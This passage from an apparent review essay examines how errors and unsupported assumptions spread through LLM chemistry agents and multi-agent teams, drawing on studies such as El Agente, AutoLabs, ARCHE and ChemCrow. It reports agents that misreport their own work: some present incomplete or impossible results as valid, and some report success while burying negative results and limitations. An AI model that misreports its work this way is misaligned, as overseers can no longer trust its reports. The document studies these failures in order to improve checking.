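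A predictor's error can become a premise in the same way. Suppose an agent asks a program for the product of a reaction and receives a SMILES string for the wrong molecule. It then uses other programs to calculate the formula, mass and functional groups from that string. These calculations are exact, and their results agree because they describe the same wrong molecule. The agent may take this agreement as confirmation, though none of the programs has tested whether the reaction gives that product.

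In tests by Yu and colleagues, the product predictor was right 78% of the time. At that rate, even a perfect mass calculator that relies on the predictor will give the right mass for the real product only about 78% of the time. If a synthesis needs three such predictions and their errors are independent, all three will be right about 47% of the time (0.78³). The 47% is calculated rather than measured, because the tests asked for one prediction at a time and did not follow errors through a longer plan.

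Some tools attach warnings that could help an agent catch errors. The toxicity predictor in *ChemToolAgent* includes a note that its result comes from a neural network and may be inaccurate. In one run, the agent acted on this warning and checked a chemical database, which listed the compound as fatal if swallowed. The agent changed its answer from non-toxic to toxic, which was wrong according to the benchmark. But the question had asked whether the compound was a hazardous substance with documented toxicity, so the database entry was arguably a better answer than the benchmark's.

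### Using agents to correct tools

In *ChemHAS*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce prediction errors before they reach the rest of the reasoning. Their method wraps a tool in an agent, which can question the tool's output before passing on an answer. Another agent can then use the pair as a single tool.

The method searches for a good arrangement in two stages. It first wraps each tool by itself, measures accuracy on a set of practice questions, and keeps adding layers until a new one no longer improves accuracy. It then combines the best tool with other high-scoring ones and repeats the process. All the agents use GPT-4o.

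On a test of molecular properties, average accuracy rose from 74% with a single agent to 81% with the stacked agents. Accuracy in predicting reaction products rose less, from 87% to 90%, and a specialised program working alone reached 91%. The reaction test had only 100 reactions, so these three scores differ by only a few questions.

The method may also be unreliable at choosing the best stack. On one set of toxicity questions, the stack with the highest practice score (0.85) scored lowest in the final test, with 74.9 out of 100, while the one with the lowest practice score (0.78) scored 92.3. The paper reports only the best results, so a user who chose a stack in advance might see less improvement.

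In one example, a tool gave the wrong SMILES string for cyclopropane, a ring of three carbons, and the agent recognised the mistake and got the right string from a second tool. In another, the description was of a chain of sugars, but one of the two tools returned something that was not a sugar chain, so the agent chose the other tool's answer. Both decisions relied on GPT-4o's own knowledge of chemistry, and both errors were easy to see. The misplaced nitrogen in the DMAP string would be much harder to catch this way.

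Comparing answers catches errors only if the tools or models make different mistakes. *CompMat-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on materials simulations, found six tasks out of 94 on which several agents failed with the same wrong input. On one of them, all four agents made the same mistake in a line describing the forces between two layers of atoms, although they used different base models. If one agent had reviewed another's work, it might well have approved the line.

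Occasionally, a stacked agent does not choose between conflicting answers. Li and colleagues consider this uncommon but partly good, even though it lowers the accuracy score. It also shows the next step that the tools disagreed, which a confident choice of one answer would hide.

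## How claims pass between agents in a team

Many chemistry systems consist of several agents, each with its own instructions and context. One agent's claim reaches the others only through a message or shared file, which may leave out how much support the claim had.

### Why developers divide the work

*El Agente* (Zou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical team, El Agente Q, which runs quantum chemistry calculations from a request in ordinary language. At the top, an agent called the computational chemist plans the work and assigns tasks to agents that build molecular structures, run calculations or handle files. These agents assign smaller tasks to agents below them. The lowest agents are six levels from the top.

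The main reason for this design is the limited context window. At the end of one long session, the agents' contexts added up to 204,789 tokens, slightly more than the 200,000 that the base model, Claude 3.7, could process at once. The top agent had used only 19,855 tokens, because the agents below it sent back short summaries. Zou and colleagues argue that agents also follow instructions better when they see only information relevant to their own task.

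The top agent may read that a calculation succeeded without seeing the output that would show whether it did. The test exercises took an average of 103.9 exchanges between agents, counting both orders and reports, so there are many chances for this to happen. A lower agent's report can also look much like a tool result, because agents call each other the same way they call tools. In Bronder's first tests, a tool result misled Claude Opus 5 more easily than its own earlier messages did, so a lower agent's guess might seem more reliable once it is reported to a higher agent.

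In *AgentChemist* (2026), Wei, Wang and colleagues built a mobile robot that carries out titrations and weighs out solids. Each message between its agents has four parts: the sender, the receiver, the task, and the state the experiment should reach. No part is meant for the evidence behind the task or the sender's doubts about it. *El Agente Forjador* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own tools for quantum simulations. Each stage of its work starts a new session in the same folder. This keeps earlier confusion out of the new session, but an earlier doubt carries over only if it is in a file or in the new session's instructions.

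### From "probably an ester" to "the ester"

In this invented example, an analyst agent reads the infrared spectrum of a compound made halfway through a synthesis. The spectrum has a strong band at 1,745 cm⁻¹, which indicates a carbon–oxygen double bond. Esters usually absorb there, but so do cyclopentanones, which have the double bond on a ring of five carbons. An ester should also show strong bands from its carbon–oxygen single bonds, but the agent has not looked for them.

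| Stage | What the agent writes | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's notes | Strong band at 1,745 cm⁻¹; probably an ester, not checked | Nothing |
| Analyst's report to the coordinator | The compound is probably an ester | The band, and the fact that nobody checked |
| Coordinator's task for the synthesis planner | Plan the hydrolysis of the ester | "Probably" |
| Planner's protocol for the robot | Add sodium hydroxide, heat to 60 °C | The ester itself |

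Each agent shortened the message as a busy chemist might. But changing "probably an ester" to "the ester" turned a claim that someone could question into a name for the material in an instruction about something else. A reviewer can confirm that the amount of hydroxide and the temperature suit an ester, and approve the protocol. If the compound is a cyclopentanone, the hydroxide may make its molecules join to each other instead.

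*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why unsupported claims pass so easily between agents. An agent has to settle on one instruction, value or search query before the next agent can act on it. An analyst agent that thought an ester only slightly more likely than a ketone would therefore send the same word as one that had confirmed the ester. In the paper's tests, which were outside chemistry, giving the next agent a signal of the first agent's uncertainty made it less overconfident with every model tried.

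However, a number alone may not be enough. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes cases where an uncertainty value is passed on but loses its link to whatever it qualified. A synthesis planner that receives "confidence 0.6" can't tell whether the figure refers to the structure, the yield or the route. Fuller descriptions avoid this problem but give the next agent more to read, as *LProp* (2026) points out, and the summaries were meant to save space.

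Summaries can also keep a claim but drop the warning attached to it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) reports tests of agents that screen risky actions. Handovers dropped the warnings from claims that someone had authorised an action, and approvals of risky actions rose sharply.

Caveats could be lost more often in a team with many levels. If each handover kept a caveat 90% of the time (an invented rate), a caveat from the lowest level of El Agente Q would reach the top, six handovers later, about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

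*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an agent left out a fact rather than a doubt. The task was to prepare reactions using a 28% solution of ammonia in water. The agent responsible for the calculations used a tool that works out a solution's concentration from its name, but entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia". The tool returned the wrong concentration, and the agent used it to calculate the amounts.

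### El Agente Q and its successor

Zou and colleagues tested El Agente Q on six university exercises at two levels of difficulty, with ten runs of each. It averaged more than 87% at both levels, but lost some marks by making assumptions. In one exercise, the agents had to calculate the energy needed to remove a hydride ion (a hydrogen atom with an extra electron) from various molecules. In one run, the calculation for the ion was missing or wrong, and the agent assumed an enthalpy of −0.5 hartree instead of repeating the calculation.

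An accurate value is about −0.525 hartree, so the guess would be off by roughly 16 kcal/mol. Every reaction in the exercise releases the same ion, so the error would shift all the energies equally and leave the order of the molecules right. However, anyone who used a single energy would be badly misled.

When Zou and colleagues tried smaller models during development, the agent that optimises structures could go ahead without a valid starting structure. Details also got lost in messages between agents, and the developers had to adjust the messages and the shared memory.

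Bai, Aldossary and colleagues (2026), in *El Agente Gráfico*, the successor paper, argue that dividing the work brings coordination and verification failures of its own. They replaced the team with one main agent and gave much of the coordination to ordinary software, which works as follows:

- A map of permitted steps determines which calculation may follow which.
- Molecules and results stay in the software as structured records, and the model refers to them by an identifier instead of copying them out as text.
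- If the model enters an invalid charge or number of unpaired electrons, the software asks it to correct the entry.

The remaining handover is to another language model, which chooses the next step when several are possible. The software gives this model a summary of the user's request.

Bai and colleagues ran the same set of six exercises with eight base models. The table compares two of them with El Agente Q, using averages per run:

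| | El Agente Q, Claude 3.7 | Gráfico, Claude 3.7 | Gráfico, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 88.3% | 93.7% | 98.9% |
| Tokens | 1.65 million | 284,000 | 84,000 |
| Requests to the model | 168 | 9 | 3 |
| Cost | $4.67 | $0.92 | $0.17 |
| Time | 1,827 s | 404 s | 228 s |

The two Claude 3.7 columns make the fairer comparison because they share a base model. Between them, cost fell by 80% and the work took less than a quarter of the time. The scores are harder to compare, because people graded El Agente Q and a program graded these Gráfico results. The new system also used different chemistry software that runs on graphics processors, which probably explains some of the speedup.

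High average scores can also hide inconsistency between attempts. Under a stricter standard that required a perfect numerical score and a high mark for the report, GPT-5 passed at least one of three attempts 99% of the time but passed all three only 51% of the time.

A single agent was not enough by itself. When Bai and colleagues gave GPT-5 only web search and the ability to run code, it failed both of the exercises they tried. It got the shape of chlorine trifluoride wrong and put the p*K*ₐ of an acid at about −5, outside the accepted range. These were isolated runs, but they suggest that the structured software was responsible for much of the system's success.

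As evidence against teams in general, Bai and colleagues cite an outside study in which multi-agent systems could perform 39 to 70% worse on tasks that require sequential reasoning. The evidence from chemistry is more mixed. *El Agente Quntur* describes a team of 58 agents that scored 90.5 out of 100 on 17 quantum chemistry tasks, while Claude Code, a general coding agent, scored 61.7. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, and the team used about a quarter as many tokens. Claude Code sometimes carried incomplete calculations into its final analysis as if they had succeeded, while Quntur more often detected the problem and went back.

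But Quntur was designed for quantum chemistry, while Claude Code had only basic help with the chemistry program. The systems in both comparisons differed in more than the number of agents. In each, the better system also had more support for keeping the steps consistent, and that support may matter more than whether one agent or 58 did the work.

### Self-checks in AutoLabs

Panapitiya and colleagues tested the parts of one team, AutoLabs, more systematically. AutoLabs turns a request into instructions for a robot that dispenses liquids and powders. A supervisor agent passes the work to five specialist agents, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, choose steps such as heating, and write the final procedure. A self-check agent then reviews it.

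They tried 20 versions of the system on five experiments, ten times each. Some versions had a single agent, some lacked tools or checks, and some used the reasoning model o3-mini instead of GPT-4o. Whenever an agent asked for clarification, the software told it to use its best judgement, so the agent had to make its own assumptions.

Of the two kinds of check, the guided one asks a model a series of narrow questions, such as whether the units are right or whether each heating step lasts long enough. The unguided one gives o3-mini the original instructions, the whole conversation and the finished procedure, and lets it make corrections until it finds no more errors, up to five times.

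To measure errors in the amounts, Panapitiya and colleagues compared each amount *x* in each vial with the correct amount *x*\*:

error = √(mean of (*x* − *x*\*)²) / (*x*\*ₘₐₓ − *x*\*ₘᵢₙ)

An error of 0.1 means that the amounts were typically off by a tenth of the range between the smallest and largest correct amounts.

Guided checks mainly improved the list of steps, while unguided checks did more for the amounts. Unguided checks reduced the error in the amounts by 37% for a single agent on GPT-4o and by more than half for every other group, compared with versions that had neither tools nor checks. Panapitiya and colleagues caution that the reviewer was a reasoning model, so some of the improvement probably came from its greater ability rather than from the checking itself. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the error also fell by more than half where the agents that wrote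 the procedure already used o3-mini.

Teams made up entirely of reasoning models kept splitting the addition of water into unnecessary steps, although both their instructions and the checks prohibited it. The extra steps wasted effort but did not make the chemistry wrong. A team with guided checks gave the most accurate amounts, with an error of about 0.03, while a single agent with the same checks produced the best list of steps.

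A human expert in the robot also failed to notice that some stirring commands were missing and that caps were assigned to the wrong plate, though the expert improved most of the procedures. On the easier experiments, procedures were less accurate when non-experts answered the agents' questions than when the system worked on its own.

### Two reviews before a calculation starts

AutoLabs reviews a procedure after the team has written it. *Autonomous Chemical Mechanistic Discovery through Agentic Reasoning and Validation* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCHE, a system built to work out how reactions happen. One agent searches the literature, another proposes mechanisms, and a planner turns the best proposal into a series of calculations. ARCHE reviews each plan in two stages before any calculation starts.

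A general-purpose model checks the logic of the plan, including whether each step produces what the next one needs, and could catch a missing calculation. ARCHE-Chem, a smaller model trained on textbooks, software manuals and expert forum discussions, then checks the settings for the quantum chemistry program and could catch a method that doesn't suit the molecule.

ARCHE-Chem, a specialist model, correctly wrote the line of keywords that sets up a calculation 65.6% of the time in one test, compared with 44.8% for the next best model. But on general questions about computational chemistry, it scored 70.7%, well below GPT-5.5's 82.7%. These results show why a second model might catch different errors, but they don't measure how many bad plans it stops.

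ARCHE's handovers also include more than a summary. The record of a proposed mechanism contains the original question, the relevant evidence from the literature and the claim to be tested. Results are linked to the calculation that produced them. Under ARCHE's rules, background from the literature may suggest a hypothesis but does not count as evidence in the final conclusion.

In one case, the calculations overturned several of the system's early ideas. The team wanted to know how blue light breaks a carbon–iodine bond in a newly discovered reaction. The light supplies 63.6 kcal/mol, but exciting the starting compound would take 102.8 kcal/mol alone, or 75.8 when it is paired with a phosphorus-containing ion. ARCHE then proposed a complex that also contains caesium. Exciting this complex takes about 64.0 kcal/mol, which matches the light's energy within the usual error of such calculations.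 This correction is encouraging, but it came from the calculations rather than the review of the plan. The case studies test the whole system, so they do not show how much the two reviews contributed.

### Is a second agent an independent check?

A reviewer is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from the planner's. Suppose a planner makes a certain mistake in 10% of its plans. If the reviewer misses 10% of those mistakes, for reasons unrelated to the planner's, the mistake gets through in 1% of plans. If whatever misled the planner always misleads the reviewer too, it gets through in 10%.

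Two agents can reasonably be expected to have some independence even when they use the same base model. A reviewer with a fresh context has not spent many steps building on the mistake, and its task is to find faults rather than to finish the job. In the 2023 study of snowballing errors, which was outside chemistry, GPT-4 could recognise most of its own mistakes. The AutoLabs results with o3-mini also suggest some independence.

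The same training may give two agents the same false belief, such as an exaggerated idea of how well a certain reaction works. CompMat-Bench showed that even different base models can share mistakes. Discussion between agents might make this worse. The model in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) suggests that repeated exposure to an unsupported claim can make agents' beliefs converge and leave the whole group overconfident.

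The systems differ in how separate the reviewer is and how much it can see:

| System and reviewer | Base model | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|
| AutoLabs, unguided check | Same as the other agents in some versions, stronger in others | The instructions, the whole conversation and the procedure |
| ARCHE, logic review | Apparently the same as the planner | The planned steps with their inputs and outputs |
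| ARCHE, settings review | Different from the planner | The proposed calculation settings |
| AgentChemist, vision supervisor | Same as the planner | The plan, camera images and sensor readings |
| Quntur, computational chemist | Same as the other agents | Results from the specialists |

*El Agente Quntur* describes a system in which one agent, the computational chemist, frames the question, reviews the evidence and decides what to report. In the benchmark, Quntur lost marks on excited states because it had planned to optimise a structure with one method and calculate the excitations with another. The developers' account, *What Quantum Chemistry Teaches Us About Building Research Agents*, reports that a human expert flagged this mistake in the plan. It also reports that agents often discover problems with a method only while running it, though a person could easily have predicted them.

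Access to evidence may matter as much as the choice of model. In the ester example, another copy of the analyst's model could look for the missing bands if it had the spectrum, but even a much better model could not if it had only the words "the ester".

AgentChemist goes further by making two separate estimates of the amount of a chemical dispensed, one from statistics on the robot's movements and one from the sound of the material, and combining them. A blocked dispenser might cause an error in the movement estimate, but it would probably sound wrong.

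Bai and colleagues give an example of how useful a check against the source can be. They asked two coding agents, Gráfico and Claude Code, to write programs that compare published measurements of porous materials with simulations. While developing its program, Gráfico found that two structure files had been swapped, so it added a check that each file matched the material described in the paper. On papers it had not seen before, the same check caught another mismatch, which Claude Code's program missed. A simulation can run without errors on the wrong material's file, so a reviewer who saw only the final number would have had no reason to object.

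## When an error is silent, and what detection does to a long run

One check can miss an error that another catches, as happened with the mismatched structure file, so whether an error is silent depends on which checks were in place. Here, an error is silent if none of those checks reports it before a decision depends on it.

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) demonstrates silent errors in agents that extract values from technical datasheets. The experimenters planted 50 failures in which the agent reached an acceptable answer through a defective process. Scoring the answers flagged none of them, while a program that checked which tools the agent had used found all 50. This result was almost guaranteed, because the experimenters had withheld the same tools that the program checked for. An agent that used all its tools on the wrong datasheet would have passed the check.

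The definition also requires that the error be reported before the agent acts on it. If someone discovers the wrong stock concentration a month after the agent dropped the first ligand, the error was silent when the agent made that decision. An unread warning in a log file doesn't count as a report either.

The table compares what different checks can reveal about four errors, three of them from earlier examples and one from Coscientist's work:

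| Error | Does the software report it? | Does a score of the final answer reveal it? | Can a chemist see it in the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code calls a function that does not exist | Yes | Yes, if the agent never fixes it | Yes |
| The agent writes COC for ethanol | No | Yes, if the answer depends on it and a reference exists | Yes |
| The agent invents an amide on the way to the correct structure of aspirin | No | No | Yes |
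| The agent assumes a stock is 0.50 M when it is 0.25 M | No | No, because nobody knows the right yield | Only that the agent never looked it up |

The wrong stock figure is the hardest error to detect. A careful reader can see that nothing supports it, but only the bottle's label or a measurement would show that it is false.

### Error messages

Agents often act on error messages, so errors that trigger one seldom last long. When ChemCrow sent synthesis procedures to IBM's robotic platform, typical problems were "not enough solvent" and "invalid purify action". Bran and colleagues describe how the agent used these messages to revise the procedure, for example by adding solvent, until the platform accepted it. But the agent stops revising when the messages stop, and the platform only tests whether the robot can carry out the procedure. Extra solvent also dilutes the reaction, which may slow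 it down without triggering an error message.

Incomplete results are harder to detect than failed requests. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection of scientific tools, points out that a partial result, unlike an explicit error, remains available for later reasoning. For example, a supplier search might return only the first page of its results. The agent could then conclude that nobody sells a starting material and plan three extra steps to make it. The database, the search program and the agent would all have worked as designed, which is why the audit treats the whole path between agent and database as the thing to test.

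When no error message appears, agents don't reliably report problems themselves. In *Plausible but Wrong* (2026), a study of agents on astrophysics tasks, the main failure when the agent lacked background information was valid code that produced plausible but incorrect results. Some of the agent's estimates were physically impossible, but it reported them as valid and never volunteered a known problem in its own output.

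### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

A score of the final answer can't reveal an error that leaves the answer unchanged, such as the invented groups in the reasoning for many of Chem-R's correct molecules. ChemCoTBench-V2, a benchmark that Guo and colleagues published in June 2026, therefore scores the answer, the steps, and adherence to the template separately on 5,620 questions of 18 kinds. The template score only measures whether the required fields are present and consistent with each other.

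The eight models followed the template almost perfectly, with average scores of at least 0.97 in every family of tasks. They did much worse on the steps, where one failed check is enough to fail a trace:

| Family of tasks | Traces that passed every rule | Traces that matched the reference throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding molecules | 31.0% | 31.9% |
| Editing molecules | 64.8% | 54.3% |
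| Predicting reactions | 38.6% | 22.6% |

In one case, Qwen3.5 Plus predicted the right product of a reaction but named a reaction type that disagreed with the reference. A score based on the product alone would count this as a complete success. If an agent then used the reaction type to choose a catalyst, the error could affect that choice.

Models differ in how often they reach the right answer through steps that don't match the reference. When the task was to add a group to a molecule, GPT-5.2 gave the right molecule 69.3% of the time, but only 17.0% of its traces matched the reference throughout. For Qwen3.5 Plus, the figures were 83.3% and 79.0%. A laboratory that compared only the models' final answers would miss this difference in their traces.

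The step checks also make mistakes. Three chemists judged a sample of 300 traces step by step, and the program agreed with their majority verdict on 87.4% of step judgements, close to the 90.1% agreement between the chemists. But one failed check fails the whole trace, so disagreements matter more in longer traces. If disagreements were independent, the program and the chemists would agree on all five steps of a trace only about 51% of the time (0.874⁵). The disagreements were concentrated in tasks with several reasonable paths, such as retrosynthesis and ranking reaction conditions, so the low scores for comparing SMILES strings are probably more trustworthy than the scores for those tasks.

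A synthesis plan can also be complete but unsound. Planning programs usually count as successful when they return a complete route to the target from materials a chemist can buy. *ReTRACE* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added an audit of the chemistry, in which a program checks the structures and a language model then looks for faults in each step. With GPT-5.6 Sol making the decisions, the agent returned at least one route for all 190 target molecules in a standard test, but the top-ranked route passed the audit for only 65.8% of them.

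The agent returned 1,250 routes in that test, and 497 failed. In 22.9% of the failed routes, carbon atoms appeared or vanished with no reagent to account for them, which a program could detect by counting atoms. Another 32.8% contained a step with no known mechanism, which takes more judgement to establish. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra gave a sound top-ranked route for 97.9% of the targets, so this problem has nearly disappeared for the best model.

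### Language models as judges

Language models are attractive judges because they can read long traces quickly. One of the earliest tests of this in chemistry went badly. Bran and colleagues gave 14 tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools. Four expert chemists rated the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness. Another copy of GPT-4, prompted to act as a teacher assessing students, also graded them.

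The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow overall. GPT-4 alone did better only on easy tasks, such as the synthesis of paracetamol, which it could answer largely from memory. The GPT-4 judge rated the answers from GPT-4 alone higher, typically because they were more fluent and looked more complete. In the 2023 preprint, Bran and colleagues wrote that the judge could not tell "clearly wrong GPT-4 completions" from ChemCrow's work. The published version concludes that such judges cannot currently replace expert assessment where facts matter.

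Bran and colleagues suggest that a model without the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade the answer. The judge's instructions may have made its grading worse, because they covered only whether an answer addressed the task and whether its overall thought process was correct, while the chemists had a separate rating for the chemistry. In the published version, even the chemists rated the two systems about equally on quality of reasoning, since both relied on GPT-4 for it. The systems differed mainly in factual accuracy, which the judge did not grade separately.

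Newer judges do much better, though often on narrower questions. ChemCrow's first author, Andres M Bran, later developed Synthegy, which uses a language model to score synthesis routes against a chemist's request, such as forming a certain ring early. EPFL's *AI helps chemists design molecules step by step* reports a double-blind study in which 36 chemists made 368 valid evaluations and agreed with the system 71.2% of the time on average. Perfect agreement shouldn't be expected, because whether a route fits a request is partly a matter of opinion.

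Some models judge synthesis routes much better than others. In an earlier account of the same work, *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation*, Bran, Neukomm and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini judged even short routes no better than chance. Larger models did well on short routes but struggled with routes of up to 50 reactions, where they tended to discuss reactions in groups instead of one at a time and so overlooked important details. Even the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far from perfect on those routes. It is now an old model, but the problem is relevant to agents because their traces can be much longer than a synthesis route.

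The audit that Xie and colleagues built comes closer to what an agent's judge would need to do, because it rates whether the chemistry is sound. A researcher with a background in synthetic chemistry reviewed 59 routes and agreed with the audit on 57 of them, and on 267 of their 274 steps. This is much closer agreement than ChemCrow's judge achieved, but the review was not blind and covered routes to only six molecules. The audit also includes structural checks by a program, so the agreement can't be attributed to the language model alone.

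Two other studies show why one good agreement figure does not establish that a language model is a reliable judge. In *ChemExplain* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 600 chemistry questions and agreed closely with human experts, scoring 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they were rating the quality of the questions, including whether each had an unambiguous answer, not looking for mistakes in reasoning. In *LeMat-Synth* (2025), four candidate judges scored synthesis procedures that language models had extracted from papers. The judges disagreed with each other more than with the human experts, so a different choice of judge could have changed the scores.

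None of these studies planted an unsupported assumption in an agent's trace and measured how often the judge found it. That would be the most useful test for this question.

### Human readers

Experts can notice problems that no rule describes. Before two laboratory syntheses, chemists reviewed and revised both routes that Xie and colleagues' agent had proposed. In one, an unprotected acid group would have competed with the group the chemists wanted to react. The agent had also placed a coupling late in the route, where crowding around the reacting atoms would have lowered the yield. An audit for impossible steps could easily miss these problems, because the steps are possible but unlikely to work well.

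Human readers miss errors too, as when an expert overlooked missing stirring commands in AutoLabs's procedures. A campaign like the one Liu and colleagues ran involves hundreds of tool calls, and few chemists would have time to read them all closely. A person often sees only the final report.

### Errors that became stories

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records in unusual detail how silent errors come to light in the daily use of one personal assistant. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, including summaries of notes and news, and sends the results to its owner by chat message. It does no chemistry work, and a single case can't show how common such failures are elsewhere.

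Over eight weeks in 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while all the automated indicators looked normal. In four of them, plausible but false content reached the owner. One began with a malformed character:

1. The character interrupted a request to the language model, and the server returned an error message.
2. A logging mistake put that message where the next program expected the results of reading the owner's notes.
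3. The model had to find themes in this material, and it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models.
4. The owner received the analysis as part of a routine digest.

Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". A crash would have left a gap that the owner might have noticed, but the false analysis filled it with something that looked right. A chemistry agent could do the same if an instrument's error text ended up in a file of results and the agent had to explain the trend. An agent can avoid this. Liu and colleagues' agent flagged two wells as failed transfers instead of interpreting them.

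The owner discovered roughly 70% of the failures by reading what the assistant sent. Most of the failures triggered none of the system's 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The longest was a backup that failed because it lacked a permission. The diagnostic programs lacked the same permission, so for weeks they returned nothing, which looked as if nothing was wrong. A laboratory has the same problem with a blank reading, which could mean that there is no product or that the instrument never injected the sample.

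Wu found 67 checks that had passed every time for months without running any code. Wu also reviewed 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, although they might have given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. This suggests that automated checks are much better at catching errors that someone has already thought of.

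The 70% figure warrants some caution. The sample includes only failures that the tests had missed, so the tests were bound to look bad. It also leaves out failures nobody has discovered yet. The owner was also the developer and probably read the output more closely than most users would. Wu classified the incidents with Claude's help and without independent reviewers.

### A simple model of detection

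When an agent makes occasional mistakes, its chance of completing a long run correctly depends on how often later steps repair them, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose a run has *n* steps, and each step adds a false claim that the result depends on with probability *p*. Each later step finds and repairs that claim with probability *q*. A claim from step *i* has *n* − *i* steps after it, so it survives them all with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. The chance that step *i* leaves behind a surviving false claim is therefore *p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. If the steps are independent, the chance of ending with no false claims is the product over all steps:

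*P* = ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ [1 − *p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ]

With *p* = 0.05, the formula gives these values:

| Chance of repair at each later step (*q*) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.08 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The inputs are illustrative, not measurements of any agent. As a run gets longer, the chance that it is clean falls towards zero without repair but levels off with it, because repair eventually removes false claims about as fast as new ones arrive. In a long run, an average of *p*/*q* false claims remain at the end, and the chance of having none is close to *e*^(−*p*/*q*). Halving the rate of mistakes therefore helps about as much as doubling the rate of repair.

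This counts against the simplest version of the worry about long runs. An agent that repairs just one in ten of its earlier false claims at each step does as well over 50 steps as an agent without repair does over ten. But the formula depends on generous assumptions, and the result can change a lot when they don't hold.

### How the result changes under less generous assumptions

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.3 otherwise. The proportions are again invented.

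| Assumption | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The model as it stands | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| No later step can find a fifth of the false claims | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Only the next three steps examine a claim | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| The agent dismisses half the problems it finds, for good | 0.71 | 0.26 |

Each change has a modest effect over 10 steps and a large one over 50. Each makes some false claims permanent, so the chance of a clean run keeps falling as the run gets longer instead of leveling off.

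The formula assumes that each later step has an independent chance of finding the mistake. Evidence from coding agents suggests that the same model often repeats it instead. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), when an agent failed a task without noticing in all five attempts, its wrong solutions were nearly identical, which suggests that it misread the task the same way each time. Of the tasks that GPT-5 or Llama 4 failed this way, both models failed 49%. But on 16 tasks, just one of the four models tested failed this way, so a second model would sometimes have helped.

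Chemical tools can also provide fairly independent checks. Xie and colleagues' agent used five programs that suggest reactions. Steps suggested by only one program failed the audit 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for steps suggested by two. Some of this difference may arise because programs agree more often on easy reactions.

Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes, as in the experiments on snowballing. If the agent never repairs its mistakes, this does not change the chance of a clean run, because a run with one false claim has already failed. It matters more when the agent repairs them, since one early error may leave several false claims to find.

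In the formula, an agent is as likely to find a mistake from step 1 at step 50 as at step 2. Real agents probably check a claim most closely soon after making it, because later they may have only a volume calculated from it or a summary that leaves it out.

The formula counts a run as clean if the agent repairs the claim at any point before the end, even if a robot has already acted on it. In the stock-solution example, only one step, the calculation, comes between the assumption and the pump. With *q* = 0.3, the wrong volume would reach the flask 70% of the time, and a later repair could correct the conclusion but not recover the sample.

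Agents can detect a problem and still not fix it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which tested agents on 100 research tasks, describes agents that recognised a problem such as a broken baseline and carried on without fixing it. Similarly, Xie and colleagues trained a small model to criticise proposed reactions and found that it would flag a flawed reaction in its text but still use it in the final route. Further training on complete planning runs helped. Over the whole training programme, the number of sound top-ranked routes rose from 11 to 23 out of 40.

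If an agent ignores half the problems it finds but checks for them afresh at each later step, the chance of a clean 50-step run is 0.71. If it dismisses them for good, the chance is 0.26. Agents that explain away a conflicting spectrum, as one did in *Crucible*, are closer to the second case. The formula doesn't account for new errors that repairs can cause. In Wu's records, a fix for one silent failure stopped twenty other scripts partway through without warning.

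No later step checks a claim that the agent makes in its last step. Even if every step found all earlier mistakes, the chance of a clean run could not exceed 0.95 when *p* = 0.05. With *q* = 0.3, about two thirds of the false claims that survive a long run come from its last three steps. One extra review at the end, with the same 30% chance of finding each mistake and no new claims of its own, would raise the chance of a clean run from 0.84 to 0.89.

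The last steps may also be worse than average, because the agent writes its conclusions there. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* reports rates of 78.1% for reporting success while burying negative results, 62.2% for leaving out critical limitations, and 60.8% for leaving contradictory evidence unaddressed. In such cases, the trace may contain everything needed to find the error, but a chemist who receives only the report would not see the error.

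## Whether experiments correct the error

The best reply to the worry about unsupported claims is that experiments can check them. If an agent is wrong about what a reaction makes, the predicted product won't be in the flask. Another program or a second agent may share the mistake, but the outcome of the reaction doesn't depend on what they predict. On this view, an agent that runs a laboratory should be safer than one that only writes, because it keeps testing its claims.

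Experiments sometimes correct an agent. The system that OpenAI and Molecule.one built doubted that TEMPO would help the Chan–Lam coupling, but the measured yields showed that it helped.

But an experiment can correct a wrong claim only if the measurement is sound, the result depends on whether the claim is true, and the agent revises the claim in response. In the stock-solution example, an accurate measurement did not correct the error because either the stock or the ligand could have caused the low yield.

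### Results that fit more than one explanation

A short formula shows how much a result should count. The odds of a claim against a rival are the probability of the claim divided by the probability of the rival, and a new result changes them like this:

odds after = odds before × P(result, if the claim is true) / P(result, if the rival is true)

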